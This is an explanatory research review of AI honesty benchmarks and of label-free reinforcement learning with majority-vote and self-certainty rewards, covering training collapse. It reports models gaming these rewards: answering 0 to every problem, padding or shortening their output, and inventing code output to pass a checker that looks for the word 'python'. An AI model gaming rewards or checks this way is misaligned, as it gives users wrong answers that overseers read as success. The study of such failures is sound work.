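AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. According to the firm, the benchmark's main index, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

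Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The firm's figures from late October were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Leading models therefore differ greatly in how often they guess. Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily make a model guess less, since GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the same benchmark.

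A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer almost every question. In an earlier round of results from 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In the same round, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, and an index of 43. If the index is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and gave no definite answer to at most 9%. Neither accuracy nor hallucination rate alone is enough to judge a model.

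Some tests have started to offer models a way to decline. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, was one of the nine benchmarks in the 2025 survey that gave no credit for "I don't know." Artificial Analysis uses the exam's multiple-choice questions in one of its newer indexes, with an added option to decline.

### Learning confidence from agreement, then correcting it

These benchmarks can penalize wrong guesses because they have a complete answer key. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) studies how few correct answers a model needs to learn to estimate its own reliability. Its method, EliCal, has two stages.

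In the first stage, the model answers each of about 560,000 factual questions once with its most likely wording and 20 more times by sampling. A larger model judges how many of the samples have the same meaning as the first answer. That fraction is the confidence target for the question, so 18 matches out of 20 give a target of 0.9. The researchers then train a small added component to predict this target from the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model has answered. This stage does not use the correct answers to the questions.

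The second stage continues training, using as few as 1,000 questions with known answers. The target is now the share of the 20 samples that are correct. If the model gave the same wrong answer in 18 of the 20 samples and never got the question right, the target changes from 0.9 to 0.

Both stages minimize the squared difference between prediction and target, as the Brier score does. The first stage therefore rewards honest predictions of how often the model agrees with itself, and only the second stage turns these into predictions of how often it is right.

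The original model's weights stay fixed during training, so its answers don't change. The training therefore can't raise agreement by making the model more certain, which can happen when training rewards a model for being certain of its answers.

The table shows AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and 2WikiMultihopQA questions require combining several facts. The averages cover the five datasets that supplied the training questions and five others.

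| Method | Questions with known answers | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average, training datasets | Average, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| First stage only | 0 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Both stages (EliCal) | 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Second stage only | About 560,000 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

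Agreement predicted correctness very well on TriviaQA but was almost useless on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the model repeated its wrong answers nearly as consistently as its right ones. Someone with only the agreement scores could not tell which case they were in. Adding 1,000 labeled questions raised AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA from 0.54 to 0.82, close to the result of training on all the labels.

The first stage also helped, since 1,000 labels without it gave an average of only 0.73. The added component seems to learn how to detect the model's confidence from the agreement data, and then to learn from the labels when that confidence is misleading. The full method did just as well when the first stage used two samples per question instead of 20.

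AUROC measures only ranking, so a model whose scores were all 20 points too high would have the same AUROC as a calibrated one. The model's agreement scores were in fact generally too high before correction.

The researchers drew the 1,000 labeled questions at random from all five training datasets, so the labels covered the kinds of question on which agreement failed. The other five datasets also contain short-answer factual questions, many of them based on Wikipedia. In a harder test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, EliCal beat training on labels alone, even when that training used all 560,000 labels. On tasks that people can't check, the labels would have to come from easier questions, where the model's confidence may be misleading in different ways.

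## What happens when confidence or agreement becomes the training reward?

Unlike EliCal's training, reinforcement learning changes the model's answers. If the reward is the model's own confidence or the agreement among its answers, accuracy often rises at first about as fast as it would with an answer key. With longer training on many questions, accuracy usually falls, in some runs almost to zero, while the reward keeps rising.

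### The rewards

The best-known label-free reward comes from test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025. Samples that match the majority answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

Most of the training algorithms then compare each reward with the average for the same question. If five of eight samples answer 42 and receive a reward of 1, while the other three receive 0, the average is 0.625. The five are 0.375 above the average and the three are 0.625 below it, so the update makes the five more likely and the three less likely, whether or not 42 is correct.

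Certainty rewards use the model's output probabilities instead of a vote. In the table, *pₜ* is the probability the model gave to the token it sampled at position *t*, and *Pₜ* is its full distribution over possible tokens at that position. *U* is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are identical.

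| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty (used in Intuitor) | Average of KL(*U* ‖ *Pₜ*) | Distributions far from uniform |
| Negative token entropy (used in RENT) | −(average entropy of *Pₜ*) | Little doubt about each next token |
| Average log-probability | Average of log *pₜ* | Likely tokens |
| Sequence probability | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ* | A likely output as a whole |

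With only two possible tokens, an even split has a self-certainty of 0, a 90/10 split 0.51, and a 99/1 split 1.61. As with the majority vote, none of the formulas uses the correct answer.

### Sharpening

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. Training then maximizes

expected reward − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

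where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution. The best new model multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

He and colleagues apply this solution to the majority-vote reward. Let *p* be the total probability of outputs that end in the majority answer. Their reward is 1, so the solution multiplies their probability by e^(1/β). The other outputs have a reward of 0, which multiplies their probability by 1. After rescaling, the majority answer has probability

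*p* · e^(1/β) / (*p* · e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose β is 1, a wrong answer leads with 40%, and the correct answer has 30%. The table shows three rounds, each using the previous round's solution as its reference.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading answer (wrong) | 40% | 64% | 83% | 93% |
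| Correct answer | 30% | 18% | 8% | 3% |

If the leading answer were correct, the same arithmetic would raise accuracy from 40% to 93%.

A real training step moves only part of the way to the solution, but in the same direction. The penalty often does little to slow this movement. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a β of 0.001. At that value, the full solution would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^1000, making it practically certain in one round. With so weak a penalty, the change is gradual mainly because each update is small.

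He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if the same answer keeps its majority and each update makes it more likely. They extend the analysis to the certainty rewards, which also move probability toward outputs the model already favors, a process known as sharpening.

If sharpening acted on each question separately, its gains would stop at the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. Suppose the correct answer is the most common one on half of the questions, with 40% of samples, and trails another answer on the other half, with 30%. A single sampled answer is then right 35% of the time, and sharpening would raise this to 50%.

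In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-7B on a small set of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The share of samples that gave the majority answer quickly reached its maximum, and accuracy leveled off after about 125 weight updates. In their main results, majority voting raised accuracy on these problems from 7.5% to 22.1%. Training with the correct answers raised it to 62.7%, but the model may have memorized some answers, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same problems.

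He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, they checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. Its correctness had changed on only 3 of the 25 problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model had become more certain of the answer it already preferred. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. However, training on wrong answers can still improve accuracy on other problems.

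Sharpening can leave a model unable to solve problems it once could, and average accuracy can hide this loss. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites a study of self-generated rewards that pooled results from three models. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%, yet their single-sample accuracy stayed flat or rose.

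### Accuracy rises, then falls

On large sets of problems, accuracy often rises and then falls instead of leveling off at this ceiling. He et al. trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and another with the answer key. They tested both on three sets of competition problems, sampling 32 solutions per problem. Early in training, the label-free model matched or outperformed the supervised one. Later, its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, a stage called collapse.

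The researchers also tracked reward accuracy, or how often the label-free reward matches the reward the answer key would give. Gupta and Joshi report that in one majority-vote run, it fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, by which point the reward was wrong slightly more often than right. In a run from another study in their survey, the share of correct samples fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

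He et al. tried to prevent this collapse for five label-free rewards by adjusting the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of samples per question. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the problems.

Shafayat and colleagues found a similar pattern with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on the DAPO problems roughly doubled the model's accuracy, which peaked after about 400–600 steps at about 75% of the level that training with the answer key eventually reached. Accuracy then fell, and the model's KL divergence from its original version rose sharply at the same point. Training on an easier set of 12,000 problems also led to collapse, but only after more than two passes through them.

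According to He and colleagues, the choice of settings affects when collapse occurs rather than whether it does. That may not hold for every model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable when they trained it on mathematics with majority voting. Its developers had pretrained it on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. A general-purpose Qwen model improved on science questions and then collapsed after about 500 steps, and a Llama model got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose. The stable model might also have collapsed in a longer run, but these results show that the starting model matters a good deal.

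### Shorter answers and repeated text

The certainty rewards have shortcuts of their own, which follow from their formulas. The table compares three invented outputs.

| Output | Sequence probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A solution of 10 tokens, each with probability 90% | 0.35 | −0.105 |
| A bare answer of 2 tokens, each with probability 90% | 0.81 | −0.105 |
| The 10-token solution plus 90 repeated tokens, each with probability 99% | 0.14 | −0.020 |

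Sequence probability is highest for the bare answer because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Average log-probability is similar for the first two outputs but higher for the padded one. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a model can predict its next repetition almost perfectly, so repeating it raises the average.

When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards, sequence probability led to overly short answers, while average log-probability and token entropy led to repetitive text. The researchers suggest that correcting for length would probably reduce the shortening, but the usual correction is to take the average, which makes repetition more likely.

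In He and colleagues' experiments, majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. But Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty collapsed in every setup they tried. On mathematics it collapsed after about 200 steps, even with the model that stayed stable under majority voting. The two groups used different models and data, and He and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reward, so self-certainty may just be more sensitive to these choices. Gupta and Joshi list its stability as an open disagreement.

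### The same answer to every question

Models can exploit majority voting too. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model would earn the full reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

Rahman and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. One question was how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 g of water. The model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of *k* times its speed. The model derived the correct speed, τ₀/*k*, and again answered 0. All the samples agreed on 0, so both outputs received a reward of 1.

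The vote counts only final answers, which may be why the reasoning stayed intact. Someone who read these two outputs could still recover the right values. Reading the outputs would not have helped with the collapsed model of Shafayat and colleagues, which produced essentially random tokens followed by a stock answer that barely depended on the question.

Shafayat and colleagues note that giving the same answer to every question is an optimal strategy under this reward. A model that gave each question its own answer, and repeated that answer on every attempt, would earn just as much, whether or not the answers were right. The formula alone is therefore not enough to explain why training would end with one answer for all questions instead of sharpening the answer to each question separately.

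### Why do small problem sets resist collapse?

Collapse appears to depend on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO-17k with 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When the researchers repeated the three smallest settings with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

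When trained on 32 problems, the model's answers soon agreed with one another almost completely, yet its accuracy stayed high. So near-total agreement doesn't by itself mean a model has collapsed. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's behavior on those problems without altering it much overall. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

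Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a more specific mechanism, using a simplified model with *N* yes-or-no problems. The log-odds that the learner answers Yes to problem *i* are

*zᵢ* = *uᵢ* + λ*v*

Here *uᵢ* affects only problem *i*, while *v* affects every problem, and λ sets the strength of this shared effect. In a language model, *v* could stand for anything that moves all the answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number.

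The learner samples three answers to a problem and rewards the majority. If it answers Yes with probability *p*, the average push toward Yes is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

which is positive when Yes leads and negative when No leads. With a learning rate η, the log-odds change at the rate

(η/*N*) · *F* for this problem + ηλ² · the average *F* over all problems

The first term, sharpening, slows as *N* grows because each problem comes up less often in training. The second term, the shared effect, doesn't slow down, because *v* moves no matter which problem comes up.

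If equal numbers of problems lean toward Yes and No, the average *F* is zero and *v* doesn't change. But random sampling will eventually tilt all the problems slightly toward the same answer. The table shows how a small tilt toward Yes, which adds 0.21 to the log-odds, affects two pairs of problems.

| Probability of Yes before the tilt | *F* before the tilt | *F* after the tilt | Sum after the tilt |
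|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | +0.048 and −0.048 | +0.068 and −0.024 | +0.04 |
| 90% and 10% | +0.072 and −0.072 | +0.063 and −0.081 | −0.02 |

When the learner is undecided, with a probability between about 21% and 79%, the tilt creates a further push toward Yes and so reinforces itself. Outside that range, where the learner is already confident, the push goes the other way and the tilt shrinks.

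Collapse therefore depends on a race. Sharpening makes the learner confident on each problem, which stops the tilt from growing. With more problems this takes longer, and the tilt has more time to grow until it flips the answers on the losing side. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

*N*c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*)

where δ is the size of the initial random tilt and *G* is smaller for learners that start out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

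In simulations, the learner's initial majority answer was correct on 80% of the problems. In one setting the critical number was about 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting level, and above it the learner gave every problem the same answer and accuracy fell to chance. Other values of λ moved the critical number anywhere from 60 to 8,740, so the fact that 536 is close to the range He and colleagues found is not evidence for the theory.

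Ding also tested the mechanism in a small neural network that judged whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In one version, swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the output, so the network could not shift all its answers in the same direction, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias it happened in nearly every run. This is good evidence that shared effects can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

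The theory was less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Predictions made from the network before training fell on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. For one confident network, the theory predicted no growth in the tilt, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding found that training can change how strongly problems affect one another, which the theory treats as fixed. However, this did not explain the failures in that type of network.

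If collapse requires many problems, label-free training should be safest on small sets. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition, training did not collapse, and accuracy rose both on those problems and on AIME 2024.

### Can anything prevent collapse?

The simplest precaution is to stop training early, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small labeled set to find the right moment.

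Another approach keeps the model from influencing its own reward. If the original model votes once and the labels then stay frozen, answering 0 to everything earns nothing on questions with another label, but any wrong labels stay wrong. Freezing a certainty score can also backfire. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the model learned to exploit a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed along with the model kept working for the study's 150 steps.

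*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares the model's answers to each question with its answers to a rephrased version. This makes it harder for the model to earn reward with an answer that depends on the question's exact wording. In tests on three Qwen models, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply during training, while the accuracy of votes across the two versions stayed stable. But a model that answered 0 to every question would still earn the full reward, because its answers to both versions would match.

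Zhang and colleagues reward the reasoning as well as the result. At each step of a solution, they check whether the model already assigns a higher probability to its own final answer than to the answers other samples reached. The model tends to settle on its final answer earlier in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. Trained with this reward and a bonus for exploring unlikely steps, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% when trained with an answer key. The check requires competing answers, so it can't be used once every sample gives 0 as its answer.

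Other methods reward variety directly. Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the samples give very few distinct answers, and use the model's confidence to improve the vote. Together, the two changes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 from 22.1% to 23.5%, far below the 62.7% from training with the correct answers.

Ding tried a bonus for balancing answers across all problems. Majority voting makes the model more certain on each problem, while the bonus discourages giving the same answer everywhere. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the neural network, it kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task. Sorensen and colleagues' mutual information score has the same weakness.

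*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a bonus for rare answers. Each sample receives −*c* · log(share of samples with the same answer) in addition to its majority-vote reward. If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven gets 1 + *c* · log(8/7), and the eighth gets *c* · log 8. The eighth gets more when *c* is above 1/log 7, or about 0.514. When all but one of *G* samples agree, the threshold is 1/log(*G* − 1).

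The researchers tested this on 128 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing the problems so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without the bonus, at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer on 66–79% of the problems they counted. With the bonus at *c* = 0.6, this happened on at most 2%. A common algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. The bonus worked when the researchers added it before this division but failed when they added it after.

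| | One sample is correct | At least one of 32 samples is correct | Correct after a separate model picks from 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority vote with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers available but made any single answer less likely to be right. Before training, a single sample was correct 35.4% of the time, and training with the bonus barely improved on that. When a separate model picked the answer, the untrained model did best, at 60.3%.

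Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question, an exploration bonus that treats all answers alike never changes the order of their probabilities. If a wrong answer starts with 40% and the correct one with 30%, the bonus can keep the correct answer from disappearing but can't make it the more likely of the two. Raising the sampling temperature affects only how fast the model collapses. Their analysis doesn't cover effects between questions, which can change the order for better or worse.

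Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that stabilizers using no outside information delay collapse but can't correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. They also conclude that even a small amount of external checking does much better.

Outside information can also enter training before reinforcement learning starts. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on about 43,500 worked solutions to mathematics problems, all with correct final answers. The model then improved under the majority-vote reward, and it improved more if they had first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not help under this reward. The reinforcement learning used no labels, but its success depended on solutions that someone had already checked.

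## Why does majority voting often help even when many votes are wrong?

A majority vote gives a model no new information about a single question, so training that only made the model more consistent on each question separately could never beat the original model's votes. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) exceeded this limit by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, using only majority votes as labels. The majority of 64 samples was right on 66.4% of the problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. After training, even single samples were right more often than the original majority.

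Taking more samples makes the majority more likely to be wrong when the model favors a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such cases from bad luck in sampling. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time. The majority is wrong 65% of the time with three samples and about 98% of the time with 101.

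Some of the improvement may have other causes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. In another study, the model reconstructed 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%, which suggests that it had memorized much of the benchmark. A Llama model reconstructed only 3.8%, yet TTRL still raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 48.6% to 63.7%.

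The model needs some ability to start with. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), TTRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 21.3 points on MATH-500 but by only 0.3 points on a set of logic problems, where the model's initial accuracy was 1.5%.

### Wrong labels can give correct rewards

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42, and the model samples ten answers. The majority-vote reward correctly gives 0 to any wrong sample that differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer isn't 42 either.

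| Sampled answers | Majority answer | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 42 four times, six other answers once each | 42 | 10 of 10 |
| 17 twice, 42 once, seven other answers once each | 17 | 7 of 10 |
| 17 seven times, 42 three times | 17 | 0 of 10 |

In the middle row, the two 17s wrongly get a reward and the 42 wrongly gets none, but the other seven samples correctly get 0. Rewards are mostly correct when the wrong answers are scattered and mostly wrong when they agree.

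Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, where its answers were very scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the original model's samples. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the majority-vote labels were. Label accuracy rarely exceeded 50% during training, while reward accuracy stayed above 75%.

High reward accuracy alone doesn't explain the improvement, though. The model initially got only 12.9% of its samples right on these problems, so a reward of 0 for every sample would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught it nothing. The training algorithm also compares each reward with the average for the problem, which is 0.2 in the middle row of the table. The two 17s are 0.8 above the average, and every other sample, including the correct 42, is 0.2 below it. On this problem alone, training would push the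 model toward 17 even though seven of the ten rewards are correct.

### How errors cancel across a batch

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) argues that the effect of a wrong label depends on the other problems in the same batch. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's weights, that gives the direction to change the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Training adds up the gradients from a batch of problems, often hundreds, and then updates the weights. Since every problem uses the same weights, the update changes the model's answers to all of them.

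In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One batch for Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a small step along the batch's update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

They compare the majority-vote update with the gold update, which is what the answer key would have produced from the same samples:

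*G*mv = (1 − β) *G*gold + *E*⊥

Here β is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that is missing, which mostly just slows learning. *E*⊥ is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the gold update. The misdirection, *R*, is the length of *E*⊥ divided by the length of the gold update, and it changes what the model learns. For example, if the gold update would move the weights 10 units east and the majority-vote update moves them 9 units east and 3 units north, shrinkage is 0.1 and misdirection is 0.3.

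Misdirection depends on how the errors from different problems add up. A hundred steps of length 1 in the same direction cover a distance of 100. A hundred steps in random directions mostly cancel and typically end about 10 from the start. Wilson and colleagues derive the formula

*R*² = ε · (*s*e² / *s*g²) · [1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρe] / [1 + (*B* − 1)ρg]

where *B* is the number of problems in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong label. The typical length of one problem's gradient is *s*g for the gold gradients and *s*e for the errors at right angles to the gold update. The average alignment between problems is ρg for the gold gradients and ρe for the errors. An alignment of 0 means they share no direction, and 1 means they are identical.

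Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the errors have the same length as the gold gradients, and ρg is 0.02. The table compares independent errors with errors that are as aligned as the gold gradients.

| Problems in the batch | Misdirection with independent errors (ρe = 0) | Misdirection with coherent errors (ρe = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
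| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Gold gradients share a direction, so their sum grows faster than the sum of independent errors. Coherent errors add up as fast as the gold gradients do, so a larger batch doesn't remove them. The number of wrong labels matters less than whether the errors are coherent. If 60% of the labels were wrong but the errors were independent, misdirection with 4,096 problems would be only 0.09.

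### Are the errors of real votes independent?

Wilson and colleagues measured the gradients of five models before training. They compared the directions of updates by their cosine, which is 1 when the directions match. Even two gold updates computed from different problems don't point in exactly the same direction, so the researchers split each set of problems into halves and calculated

*X* / √(*YZ*)

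where *X* is the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the gold update on the other. *Y* compares the gold updates on the two halves, and *Z* compares the majority-vote updates. The result estimates what the cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates would be without noise from the choice of problems. Estimation error can push it slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold vs. gold | Majority vote vs. gold | Noise-corrected cosine |
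|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

On average, the majority-vote update pointed in about the same direction as the gold update. The estimates are less precise for the Llama models, where the 95% intervals extend down to 0.92 and 0.94.

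These figures leave out problems where every sample was right or every sample was wrong, because all samples then get the same reward from the answer key and the gold update is zero. Majority voting can still change the model on such problems. When the researchers included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the noise-corrected cosine was still 0.985, but misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors seem to have no common direction, but they add a lot of noise to each update.

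In another test, the researchers flipped some of the correct rewards, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Flipping each reward *r* at random with probability ε changes its average value to ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*. Subtracting the problem's average reward removes the constant ε, so the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original size. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its original size.

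The same share of rewards was then flipped by a rule that chose the longest correct samples and the shortest incorrect ones. This favors short answers on every problem. The table shows the noise-corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

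At an error rate of about 30%, the rule turned the expected update slightly away from the gold update, while random flips did not change its direction. This comparison is the best evidence that the structure of the errors matters more than their number.

Certainty rewards also favor the same kind of answer on every problem. Corrected for answer length, the cosine for self-certainty was 0.94–0.97 on the Qwen models and 0.76–0.79 on the Llama models. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that self-certainty collapsed on a model that stayed stable under majority voting.

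*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in full training runs on arithmetic problems. Random errors in the checker mostly delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report that final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Accuracy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because training taught the model to produce more of the wrong answers that the checker accepted.

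### What carries over to other problems?

If the batch matters more than the individual label, training should also correct answers to problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in its training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the new majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (about 20%), compared with about 7% expected from resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 initially correct majority answers became wrong.

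He and colleagues found that training on one problem can improve answers to others even when it reinforces a wrong answer. They chose six problems on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base's highest-reward sample was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy on each. The reward was average log-probability rather than a majority vote. The model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. Training probably made the model more decisive in general, which helped because its most confident samples on those two problems were usually correct. Errors could not have canceled across a batch, because each copy trained on only one problem. With only two test problems, it's hard to know how common this is.

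A majority-vote version of the experiment used 32 problems chosen because the original majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but accuracy on two mathematics competitions still rose.

The ability to finish a solution and state the answer clearly is probably part of what carries over. In one of Wilson and colleagues' training runs, the share of responses from which a program could not extract an answer fell from a third at the start to 16% by the eighth step. Responses without an extractable answer always get a reward of 0, so training on even a wrong majority answer teaches the model to state an answer.

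Before TTRL training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, so mathematical difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Training raised its accuracy on the easiest problems to 71.2% and made its responses 73% shorter.

Learning to state an answer has limited value on its own. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose labels were all wrong answers generated by the same model. It did about as well as when they rewarded only correct formatting, and 8–10% worse than with correct labels. Earlier researchers had reported a smaller loss from "incorrect" labels, but Zhu and Kang found that about 16% of those labels were correct. So wrong labels may do little harm when mixed with correct ones, but they are a poor substitute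 for them.

### If the updates agree, why does training collapse?

Wilson and colleagues call the agreement between the updates local because it concerns the update at one point in training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward on the same sequence of problems and tested it on MATH-500 after 20 steps.

| | Original model | Majority vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in single-sample accuracy | – | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
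| Accuracy of the majority of 64 samples | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |

Majority voting provided most of the gain in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy. Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap at step 10, so noise from the smaller batch is probably not the main cause.

Small errors can also add up over many updates. Across nine steps, the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the gold updates and 0.001 for random rewards. This weak shared direction made the errors accumulate slightly faster than independent errors would.

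The runs lasted only 26 steps and used less than a quarter of the 29,000 training problems, while most of the collapses in other groups' experiments took hundreds of steps. When a model has learned to answer 0 to every problem, almost every label is wrong in the same way, which is an extreme case of coherent errors. Errors that are independent at the start of training can therefore become coherent later.

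In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while models trained repeatedly on a fixed set. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, they classed 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as newly learned. On problems that ended up degraded or were always wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none by the last third of training.

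For the stronger Qwen3-4B, only 0.8% of problems degraded. But Wilson and colleagues measured a noise-corrected cosine of about 1 for the same Llama model before training, so a good first update does little to guarantee a good result after many updates.

### When should majority voting work?

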